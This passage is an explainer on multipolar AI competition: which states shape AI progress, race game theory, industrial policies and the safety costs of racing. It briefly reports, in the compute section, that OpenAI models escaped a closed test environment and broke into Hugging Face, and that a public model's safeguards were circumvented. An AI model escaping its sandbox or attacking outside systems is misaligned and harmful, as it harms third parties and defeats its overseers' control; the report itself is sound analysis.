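# AI development across competing states: industrial policy, race dynamics, coordination and the effects of unilateral restraint

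## What multipolar AI development is

In multipolar AI development, three or more states can each affect how fast artificial intelligence advances and how safely. In a two-power contest, only two governments have that influence, and under a single leader, one government could slow the whole field on its own. The difference matters most when a government considers slowing down, because the result depends on how several rivals respond rather than one. Some of them may take over the work that a restriction drives abroad, along with its harm, an effect economists call leakage.

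The technology at issue is general-purpose AI, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The report groups the risks into malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks; malfunctions, including the loss of human control over a system; and systemic effects, such as effects on jobs.

### Compute, the frontier and open weights

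Developers need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Analysts often measure chip capacity in H100-equivalents, named after an AI chip made by the US company Nvidia. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, with 3.3-fold growth each year since 2022.

The frontier is the capability of the most capable AI systems at a given time. In 2026 the systems at the frontier include Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. Models from its competitor OpenAI have escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. US companies build the strongest systems, and Chinese companies follow. In September 2026, Kimi K3,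 from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked ninth in the world, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. China's strength lies partly in how many labs it has. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens in China.

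Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Companies with closed models keep the parameters and sell access. A government can order a company to stop serving a closed model, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight one. Publishing the parameters also gives near-frontier capability to countries that have trained nothing comparable but have enough compute to run the model.

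Estimates of the Chinese lag vary with the date and the measure. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. The gap looks smaller in test scores. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* gives Anthropic's best model a 2.7% lead in March 2026. A small lead in test scores can be consistent with a lag of several months, because a few points on a test may take months to gain.

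### Which states can change the course of AI

A state counts as one of the poles if dropping out of AI altogether, along with its companies and factories, would change the frontier or the risk.

The United States clearly counts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of research on AI's inputs, estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, and about 10% in China. Without the United States, the frontier would fall back by several months to the best Chinese models. The long-run loss would probably be greater. The Korea Times reports that US security agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese developers couldn't do this with US models that no longer existed, so China's current lag is a poor guide to how fast it would advance alone.

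If China dropped out of AI development, US companies would still make the most capable models, but they might change how quickly and carefully they work. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard in July, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV. Sacks was using Chinese progress as a reason against stricter rules, though his argument alone does not establish that this progress caused American policy. China also dominates the supply of critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, and Rhodium Group regards this dominance as enough to disrupt American plans for robots and other AI-driven devices.

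China's own compute is hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, half the share it estimates from customs data to be in the country. The ownership estimate excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of all Chinese compute.

Taiwan has no frontier model, yet its withdrawal would do more immediate damage to AI progress than China's. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Figures for advanced chips in general range from 62% (Insurance Journal, 2026) to over 90% (The Straits Times, *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*), presumably because the sources define "advanced" differently. Even chips made in the United States go to Taiwan for packaging, the final step that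 joins processors and memory. If Taiwanese chip production collapsed, existing models would keep running, but developers could add little new compute.

The Netherlands matters one step earlier in the supply chain because only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that chipmakers use to print the finest circuits, as Barchart's *Taiwan Semi’s Latest Breakthrough Isn’t Just Bad for ASML Stock* explains. TSMC plans to make its next AI chips, due in 2029, without ASML's newest model, which costs about $400 million, but Techzine's *TSMC* (2026) notes that it will still use ASML's existing EUV machines. A Dutch withdrawal would hurt more slowly than a Taiwanese one because factories could keep using the machines they have for as long as they could maintain them. New factories would not be able to get the machines.

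The United Arab Emirates is a borderline case. Its main assets are land, money and quick access to electricity. Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks it with the United States at the top for data-centre competitiveness, and estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life. The Emirates have announced 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, about a sixth of the 29.6 gigawatts that Stanford HAI reports for all AI data centres. But the announced capacity may not be built, and investors could put much of it elsewhere, though later and at greater cost. The war in Iran came close to testing this. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the worldwide build-out, though it could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment.

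France alone does not qualify as a pole. Stanford HAI counted one notable French model in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States and 30 from China, and Epoch AI found in May 2025 that France played only a marginal role in AI computing clusters. France votes on European Union law, which binds foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, but that law would remain in force if France left, so the pole, if there is one, is the EU.

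On this test at least four states count, and two of them have no frontier model. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) nevertheless calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race". That is a fair description of who builds the best models, but it is misleading about who can speed up or stop their development, because American dominance in AI chips depends on single-source suppliers in Asia and Europe, as Rhodium Group points out. Forecasts of the industry's structure also differ. Chatham House argues that military spending could produce a more fragmented industry that one or two actors would struggle to dominate, whereas the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) warns that the two-power structure will become more entrenched unless middle-sized countries pool their efforts.

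A stronger reason to doubt the multipolar description is that a state may host a vital supplier without being free to decide what it does. In November 2026 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began suspending some advanced orders from Chinese customers because new US rules required individual licences, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *واشنطن تشدد الخناق على الرقائق الصينية* (2026), which cites Reuters. Taiwan can change the course of AI by failing to supply chips, but it has much less freedom to choose who gets them.

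### States and their companies

Companies do most AI development. Industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. "The United States slows down" can therefore mean either that a company pauses its own work or that the government restricts every company under its authority. Domestic competitors can continue during a company's pause, but only foreign competitors can continue under a government restriction.

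Governments can still strongly influence a company's decisions. Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic shut off Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, for all users days after its launch, when someone found a way around its safeguards and US export controls became a factor. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises, distinguishes races between companies, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. Subsidies and public purchases can turn the first kind into the second.

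### Why each state may take too much risk

An externality is a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. The break-in at Hugging Face is a small example, since OpenAI ran the test and Hugging Face was harmed. The same can happen between states on a larger scale. A country that speeds up AI development keeps much of the gain in wealth and military power, while a cyberattack or an uncontrolled system may do damage anywhere. Each government therefore has reason to accept more risk than all of them would choose together.

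Game theory makes this precise with payoffs, numbers that rank the outcomes for each player. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The outcome need not be good for anyone. In the tables below, two states each choose between holding back and racing, and State A's payoff comes first. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

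**The prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by racing whether B holds back (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to race, which gives each of them 1 when they could have had 3 by both holding back. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) calls a situation a social dilemma when selfish behaviour benefits each individual but leaves everyone worse off if all behave that way. A state that holds back alone gets 0, its worst result, and raises its rival's payoff from 1 to 5. A rival who sees this restraint still prefers to race, so setting an example does not help.

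**The trust dilemma, or stag hunt**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The older name, stag hunt, comes from a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. The payoffs come from Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), whose table fits the paper's argument only if one reads the column player's payoff first. The game has two Nash equilibria, joint restraint and a joint race, and both states prefer joint restraint. A state that holds back alone still gets 0. But if its rival can see the restraint before choosing, the rival gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing.

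If A puts the chance that B will hold back at *p*, holding back brings A 10*p* on average and racing brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better once *p* exceeds one ninth, about 11%. The threshold is this low because the reward for joint restraint is large. If the reward were 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to exceed one half. More players also make trust harder. Suppose that restraint brings a reward of 3 only if all three states hold back, and that A gives each of two rivals an independent 60% chance of doing so. The chance that both hold back is 36%, too low to justify A holding back, although 60% would have been enough with one rival.

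**Chicken**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The table differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that a joint race is now worse than being left behind. A state that holds back alone gets 1, less than its rival's 5 but more than the 0 it would get by racing too. Holding back is therefore the best reply to a rival that will not stop racing, and both outcomes in which one side yields are Nash equilibria. The bargaining beforehand is dangerous because each state wants to convince the other that it will never yield, and both may succeed.

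Researchers disagree about which table fits AI. Katzke and Futerman choose the trust dilemma because they think a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks) would threaten even the winner with war, loss of control and the end of democratic government. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, choose the same game for a more optimistic reason. They argue that countries gain more from trade and joint safety work than from acting alone, because one country's use of a model does not use it up for others. Their argument is weaker for military uses, where one side's advantage is the other's loss.

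Whether a government has reason to want a safety agreement depends largely on how great it believes the danger to be. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1 each. A lone safe developer earns 0.6 while its rival earns 2.4. If disaster were impossible, there would be no dilemma, because both players would do better by racing. But unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, before accounting for that risk, the expected payoffs of two safe players and two unsafe ones are in the ratio 59 to 68, so joint safety is better once the risk exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. With these payoffs, a government that puts the risk at 5% has no reason to want an agreement, even one that everyone would keep, while a government that puts it at 20% does.

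## How states' industrial policies differ, and whether they make a race

The games in the previous section assume that every player wants the same prize and chooses only how hard to pursue it. One way to check that assumption is to look at what governments fund in their budgets and plans, which may be more capable models, wider use of existing models, or independence from foreign suppliers. Governments pursue these goals through industrial policy, which means building up a chosen industry with subsidies, public purchases, cheap power or trade restrictions.

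### What governments have committed

The US government mostly tries to clear the way for private companies. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is a list of recommendations to federal agencies rather than a budget, and its stated aim is "global dominance" in AI. It recommends that agencies repeal or revise rules that hinder AI, and that they limit AI-related funding for US states whose own AI rules might make the money less effective. It also recommends faster permits for data centres and chip factories, a stronger electricity grid, and exports of American AI to allies. President Trump signed orders on permits and exports the month the plan was published, according to the government's *AI Action Plan* website. Direct federal subsidy goes mainly to chip factories, for which Congress set aside $39 billion in the CHIPS Act of 2022.

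Private spending is many times larger. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026), a statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives, put the planned spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026, and the companies have raised their plans since.

China's central government set targets for AI use in August 2025, in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as the AI Plus opinions. It aims for over 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. The 2030 target covers only devices and agents, though The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes it as bringing AI into 90% of the economy. The State Council lists measures including state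 investment, government purchases, support for Chinese chips and a national network of computing centres. It also encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects.

China's legislature approved a new five-year plan in March 2026, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Chan reports that a $138 billion national venture capital fund has robotics and other physical uses of AI among its main targets. The fund includes private money and also serves other industries, so its public money for AI is much smaller. Among private companies, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, which is less than a quarter of what Microsoft spent in 2025.

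The European Union wants to use public money to attract private investment. It plans up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres where companies, researchers and public bodies could train and run AI models. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the EU and some of its member states will buy computing time from the winning bidders, who will build and operate the sites. ERA Portal Austria (2026) puts EU and national funding at up to €10 billion and expected private investment at €20 billion or more. The Decoder reports in *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* that American technology companies plan to spend about 20 times the combined sum.

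Much of the European public money has only been promised. According to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, €1 billion of the €5 billion that the EU itself is supposed to contribute is available now, and the rest depends on a 2028 to 2034 budget that governments have yet to agree. The Commission once hoped to choose the sites by the end of 2025, but El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that bids for the larger ones are now due on 30 December 2026 and bids for medium-sized ones in February 2027. In ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen calls the delay very regrettable and says member states wanted more time to arrange financing and contracts. Early on, the Commission received 77 proposals, when it had expected four or five.

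South Korea and India have smaller programmes. The South Korean government proposed 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in its 2026 budget and wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. In 2024, India's government approved 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, partly to give startups and researchers cheap access to AI chips.

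| | Main instruments | Sums committed | Stated aim | Binding safety duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Deregulation, faster permits, export promotion, chip-factory subsidies | Public: $39 billion for chip factories. Private: $650 billion planned by four companies for 2026 | Global dominance in AI | No general federal duty; some state laws |
| **China** | Adoption targets, state investment, public purchasing, cheap power, preference for Chinese chips | Mixed: $138 billion venture fund for several industries. Private: over $53 billion from Alibaba over three years | AI throughout the economy; self-reliance in technology | Security assessment and registration for many public AI services |
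| **European Union** | Advance purchase of computing time | Public: up to €10 billion, much of it not yet budgeted. Private: at least €20 billion expected | Technological leadership and strategic autonomy | AI Act |
| **South Korea** | State purchases of chips, support for Korean models | Public: 10.1 trillion won proposed for 2026 | A place among the top three AI powers | Risk management for the largest models under the AI Basic Act |
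| **India** | Subsidised access to chips, support for Indian models | Public: 10,372 crore rupees over five years | Wide access to AI and home-grown models | Mostly voluntary guidelines |

The sums cover different periods and different things, so they cannot be used to rank countries. For instance, American companies will spend part of their $650 billion abroad, and they would have spent part of it on data centres even without an AI boom. But the differences are large enough to show that the leading American companies can finance a frontier model without state support, while companies in most other countries cannot.

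In the United States, public money for AI does not come with safety duties. President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). US states can still act, and California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The White House also wants federal agencies to buy only from developers whose models are free of ideological bias, but this rule concerns political content and does not make models harder to misuse or easier to control.

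### How each instrument changes the speed of development

A subsidy speeds up development only if it pays for something that companies would not have done anyway. A government that gives $1 billion to a company already planning to spend $80 billion may just save the shareholders $1 billion. Subsidies matter more where private capital is scarce, as in Europe, but they can be smaller than they appear. Public funds are supposed to cover 34% of a gigafactory's cost, yet Fakti.bg reports that they apply only to the AI chips, not to buildings, networks, staff or electricity. If chips made up 60% of a site's cost, the public share of the total would be about 20%. A subsidy can also delay investment while companies wait to see who wins it. This may have happened in Europe, where nobody has started building almost two years after the Commission announced the scheme.

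Cheap power helps most where electricity is the bottleneck. The online summary of *America's AI Action Plan* contrasts American energy capacity, which has stagnated since the 1970s, with China's rapid expansion of its grid. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Jeremy Wallace puts China's new solar capacity at 315 gigawatts in the most recent year. Solar panels deliver perhaps a seventh of their rated output on average, so that capacity would supply about 45 gigawatts, about one and a half times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres. But Chinese developers are short of chips rather than electricity, so cheaper power does less for their overall speed.

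Energy subsidies influence which chips data centres buy. Charles Sun, another contributor, reports that subsidies have cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese-made AI chips, which tend to need more electricity for the same work. At half the price per unit of electricity, a chip that uses twice as much costs the same to run as a foreign chip powered at the full price.

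Public purchasing gives suppliers a customer before the private market is ready, and it can favour some suppliers over others. According to Sun, China's finance ministry has proposed that officials take 20% off the price of domestic products when they compare bids. A Chinese system priced at 120 would count as 96 and beat a foreign one priced at 100. The domestic supplier could charge up to 25% more than its competitor and still win the contract. It could spend the extra revenue on improving its products or keep it as profit.

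Europe's purchases are harder to justify on speed alone because it isn't clear who would use the capacity besides governments. Industry experts quoted by Fakti.bg say few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The tender requires an even split between training models and running them, while the experts put current demand at about 30% training and 70% running. A fifth of the capacity would therefore be reserved for training that customers do not currently want. The requirement makes more sense if the goal is to have European frontier models eventually.

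Rules or pressure to use domestic chips slow model developers down at first, because engineers have to adapt their software to less powerful hardware and some training runs take longer or fail. Domestic chipmakers, meanwhile, get the customers and practical experience they need to improve. According to Sun, the Chinese AI company Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the five-year plan was final, because compatibility had become a practical requirement for large public contracts. Chan reports that Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Part of this shift is due to US export controls rather than China's preference for domestic chips. Sun also warns that the state may be steering a whole industry towards a technical choice that turns out to be wrong, which is a risk with any policy of this kind.

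Export promotion helps fund AI development. Training a model costs the same whether ten million or a hundred million people use it, so foreign customers help pay for the next one. The White House also wants allies to build on American technology, which would make it costly for them to switch to Chinese suppliers. Chinese companies compete by giving models away. Chan notes that Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that Alibaba's Qwen models have overtaken Meta's Llama in popularity. These downloads bring in little direct revenue, but they may lead customers to Chinese cloud services, which Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding in emerging markets.

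Exports also speed up AI development in the buying countries. If the Gulf states or India receive advanced chips and models sooner, the exporting country gains revenue and influence but also helps more states to develop AI. Europe is another such buyer. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the gigafactories will still use American chips, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The policy is meant to make Europe more independent, but it will begin by sending European money to the US chip industry.

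### What would make it a race

AI development is a race between states only if it meets three conditions. The states must share a goal, because otherwise nobody can say who is ahead. Being first must bring a gain that lasts long enough to outweigh the drawbacks of hurrying. And the risk of falling behind must make each state go faster than it would if its rivals stopped.

Countries can compete, and spend heavily, without meeting these conditions. Two governments might both pay for AI in hospitals because their own patients benefit. Neither would lose if the other's hospitals improved first, and neither would cut its budget if the other did. This matters for restraint because a state in a true race would have reason to slow down if its rival did, whereas a state spending for purely domestic reasons would carry on.

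### Whether the United States and China share a goal

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition that usually means AI able to match people at most mental work. He said they care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines such as robots. According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a strategic advantage, while China is betting that adoption, low cost and integration into physical systems will matter more.

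Official Chinese documents mostly support this reading. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan finds only a modest mention of AGI in the five-year plan, which encourages researchers to explore ways of developing "general-purpose AI". The government's 2026 work report leaves the subject out. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

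Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in the same forum as Costigan, sees more similarity between the two countries. He counts 52 mentions of AI in China's new five-year plan, up from six in the last one, and repeated calls to "accelerate" its development and use. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, and both favour open-source models despite the safety risks. He finds the biggest difference in the role of the state. Washington wants to remove barriers, while Beijing wants to direct resources towards technology that does not depend on the United States.

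The contrast is also weaker on the American side than the slogans suggest. The US government shares much of China's goal of faster AI adoption. The White House regards slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the main obstacle to realising AI's potential, and proposes test centres and national standards to speed it up. China's leading companies also share some of America's goal. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and China's five-year plan includes the possibility of building extremely large computing clusters, which would be useful for training frontier models.

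It is hard to tell whether a government's policy reflects its goals or its limited resources. Chan attributes China's focus partly to official priorities and partly to shortages of compute and capital. Current Chinese policy would look much the same whether Beijing had no interest in AGI or wanted it but lacked the chips to pursue it. If chips became plentiful and the government directed them towards ever larger training runs, that would show that the shortage explains its limited ambitions today. For now, the two countries clearly share the goal of wide adoption, but it is uncertain whether their governments share the goal of building the most capable system.

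The idea of a shared goal fits other states even less well. The EU wants "strategic autonomy", which it could achieve without overtaking anyone, and South Korea would be content with third place. A country that wants to avoid dependence may still spend more when its suppliers pull ahead, but it can stop once it has a reliable alternative, even if it isn't first.

### How long a lead lasts

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line and that leaders cannot keep their discoveries to themselves. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to improve its answers by reasoning at length first. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.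 Competitors can also train their own models on the outputs of a leader's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The economic gains may also be short-lived because an early leader in AI may struggle to keep its customers. In some industries, such as social networks, customers stay with the early leader because each new user makes the product more valuable to the others. Arbel and Tokson see little of this effect in AI, where users can switch to a cheaper or better model without losing much. They acknowledge that there are strong arguments on both sides, and that companies might yet find ways to keep customers.

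Whether racing is worth the cost depends partly on how long the lead lasts. Suppose a lead earns a country an extra $10 billion a month, and racing costs $60 billion more than developing AI at a normal pace. A four-month lead would bring in $40 billion, too little to cover the extra cost, while a seven-month lead would bring in $70 billion. Estimates of the gap between leading Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier fall in this range, so a small error in the estimate could change whether racing appears worthwhile. The calculation also leaves out any damage from hurrying.

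Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads, such as those in EUV lithography and stealth aircraft, have lasted for decades because they rest on factories, capital and manufacturing skills that are difficult to copy. They think AI knowledge spreads more easily, through publications, online access and researchers who change jobs. This describes algorithms well but not compute, which depends on chips made in the kind of factories that are difficult to copy. A lead in chips could therefore outlast many leads in models. Chan thinks the United States would have a decisive advantage if the contest were only about compute and AGI.

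The best reason to expect a permanent gain is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. A country that started this process a few months early might stay ahead of its rivals permanently. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because, in AI training so far, each equal improvement has required multiplying the compute, not adding a fixed amount. If one step takes ten times the compute, two steps take a hundred times. They expect hardware and electricity to limit the leader until its rivals begin the same process. But if AI research could advance far on existing chips, the leader might gain a great deal before electricity or factories limited it.

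Even then, a technical lead would have to become political power. Mateusz, who wrote an analysis of the subject in 2025 for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates of racing often combine:

- A state could in principle develop AI that gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely.
- It would be good for the United States to be that state.
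- The United States can get there soon enough to justify the investment.
- Trying is its best option even after China and other countries react.

Someone can accept the first claim and reject the fourth, for example because they think an American project would provoke a Chinese one and leave both countries in more danger. Mateusz is especially doubtful about the third. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted, and its advantage over China is much smaller. He adds that doubts about decisive advantage don't justify complacency, because an AI system might be able to devastate civilisation without being reliable enough to give one side victory.

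Short leads can still be valuable in a crisis. JPMorganChase argues that a model like Anthropic's Mythos could widen the gap in cyber capabilities "overnight", although it expects China to develop comparable technology. A government at war might accept almost any sacrifice for a few months of superiority, but one at peace has less reason to do so unless it believes a war is coming.

Two governments will also race if both are convinced that being first brings permanent dominance, even if any lead would be temporary. Because states act on how long they expect a lead to last, they may race when its actual length makes racing unwise.

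### Whether each side speeds up because of the other

American officials often justify rapid AI development by pointing to China. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans dependent on Chinese-controlled AI. Lobbyists used the same argument to support a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states.

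Such statements, like David Sacks's argument after the release of Kimi K3, don't show that China caused the policy, because many politicians might oppose AI regulation anyway. Arbel and Tokson suggest that the race may be a "convenient alibi" for companies that would rather spend less on safety. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have an obvious reason to invest even without China, since they compete for the same customers. If Chinese development stopped, they would probably continue to build data centres at nearly the same pace, though opponents of regulation would lose one of their best arguments.

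China's response to the United States is easiest to see in chips. The government had supported chipmaking for decades, and in 2014 it set a goal of global leadership by 2030. Chan argues that American restrictions on Huawei, and then the export controls of 2022 and 2023, greatly intensified this effort. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute finds the same change when he compares the last two five-year plans. The earlier plan treated chips and AI as part of general modernisation, while the new one puts far more weight on overcoming bottlenecks and keeping control of critical technologies.

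But Beijing was responding to American restrictions as well as to better American models. A government can want its own chip industry because a foreign supplier has cut it off, even if it has no wish to be the first to build AGI. China's policy on AI adoption has even less to do with the United States. The AI Plus opinions concentrate on factories, farms, schools and health care, which a government would want to improve even without a rival.

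Advanced chips therefore come closest to meeting all the conditions for a race. The American and Chinese governments both want secure production at home, a lead can last for years, and each has increased its efforts in response to the other. Frontier models are a weaker case because it is unclear whether the Chinese government shares the American goal and whether a lead lasts. The fastest competition to build them may be among American companies. Wide adoption of AI is hardly a race, except where it serves military power or helps countries compete for the same export markets.

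### What talk of a race does

Arbel and Tokson think that the word "race" helps to create what it describes. The process resembles the security dilemma in international relations, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another. A government announces that its rival is racing and increases spending. The rival sees the increase, assumes hostile intentions and increases its own spending. The first government then treats this response as proof that it was right, so a contest can develop even if neither side wants one.

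The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* also calls the race a "self-fulfilling prophecy" and argues that it harms safety. If Washington treats every Chinese gain as an American loss, it has little reason to share tests or agree on safeguards, although no global safety standard can work without Chinese companies. The essay's claim that American policy rules out progress on international safety is too strong, because the two governments have since agreed to hold talks on AI. Its argument that fear and secrecy could lead to conflict is stronger. If each side believes that the first to reach AGI will dominate the other, and neither can see how close its rival is, a mistaken report of a breakthrough might be enough to prompt an attack on data centres or a move against Taiwan.

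Defenders of racing reply that China would compete in any case, so a change of vocabulary would only slow the United States. History gives them some support, since China adopted a national AI development plan in 2017, years before the idea of a race to AGI became prominent in Washington. Mateusz dates that idea's rise to 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published influential essays on the strategic importance of leading in AI. The USCC then recommended a programme to develop AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. American rhetoric about a race can't have created the ambitions in the 2017 plan, though it may have changed or strengthened them.

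In its strong form, the prediction that a race to AGI would be self-fulfilling implied that China would respond with a matching AGI programme. The main Chinese policy documents of 2025 and 2026 contain no such programme and focus on adoption and self-reliance. This is evidence against a rapid response, though published plans would not include a secret military project, and China might still respond later.

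The effect on American politics is easier to trace. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI, he argued that the way to beat China was to innovate faster and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, has warned that falling behind on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead is worth having, but they object that governments weigh costs against benefits for medicines, chemicals and cars, which also face foreign competition. Once officials describe AI as a race the country must win, they can reject a safety rule just because it takes time, without asking how long it would take or how much harm it would prevent.

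## How competition between states changes speed and safety

Safety work often slows AI development, as politicians assume when they reject a safety rule because it takes time. Tests can delay a release, and chips running safety experiments can't be used at the same time to train a more capable model. Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make an AI system safe. A developer without rivals can accept these losses and finish a little later, but one in a close race may finish second.

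*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies have less reason to neglect safety when being first brings little advantage. But even if the competition had no end point, companies might hurry to stay ahead, especially if the gaps between them were small.

Companies also have ordinary incentives to make safe products, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. Askell and colleagues expect these incentives to be weaker in AI, partly because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. They are probably weaker still for a state developing military AI, because it has no customers to lose and foreign victims can rarely sue it.

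### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, which could be companies or states, trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

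Suppose a strong team has capability 1.2 and chooses safety 0.9, for a score of 0.3. A weaker team with capability 0.8 can beat it by choosing safety 0.2, for a score of 0.6. The chance of disaster is then 80%, compared with 10% if the stronger team had won.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Giving up all safety adds 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 but not if they range from 0 to 10. The risk therefore falls as μ rises.

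It also depends on how much the teams mind losing. Each team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If there are *n* teams and all choose the same safety, each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose that one of them lowers its safety by 0.01:

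- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the average gain is 0.01*se*/μ.
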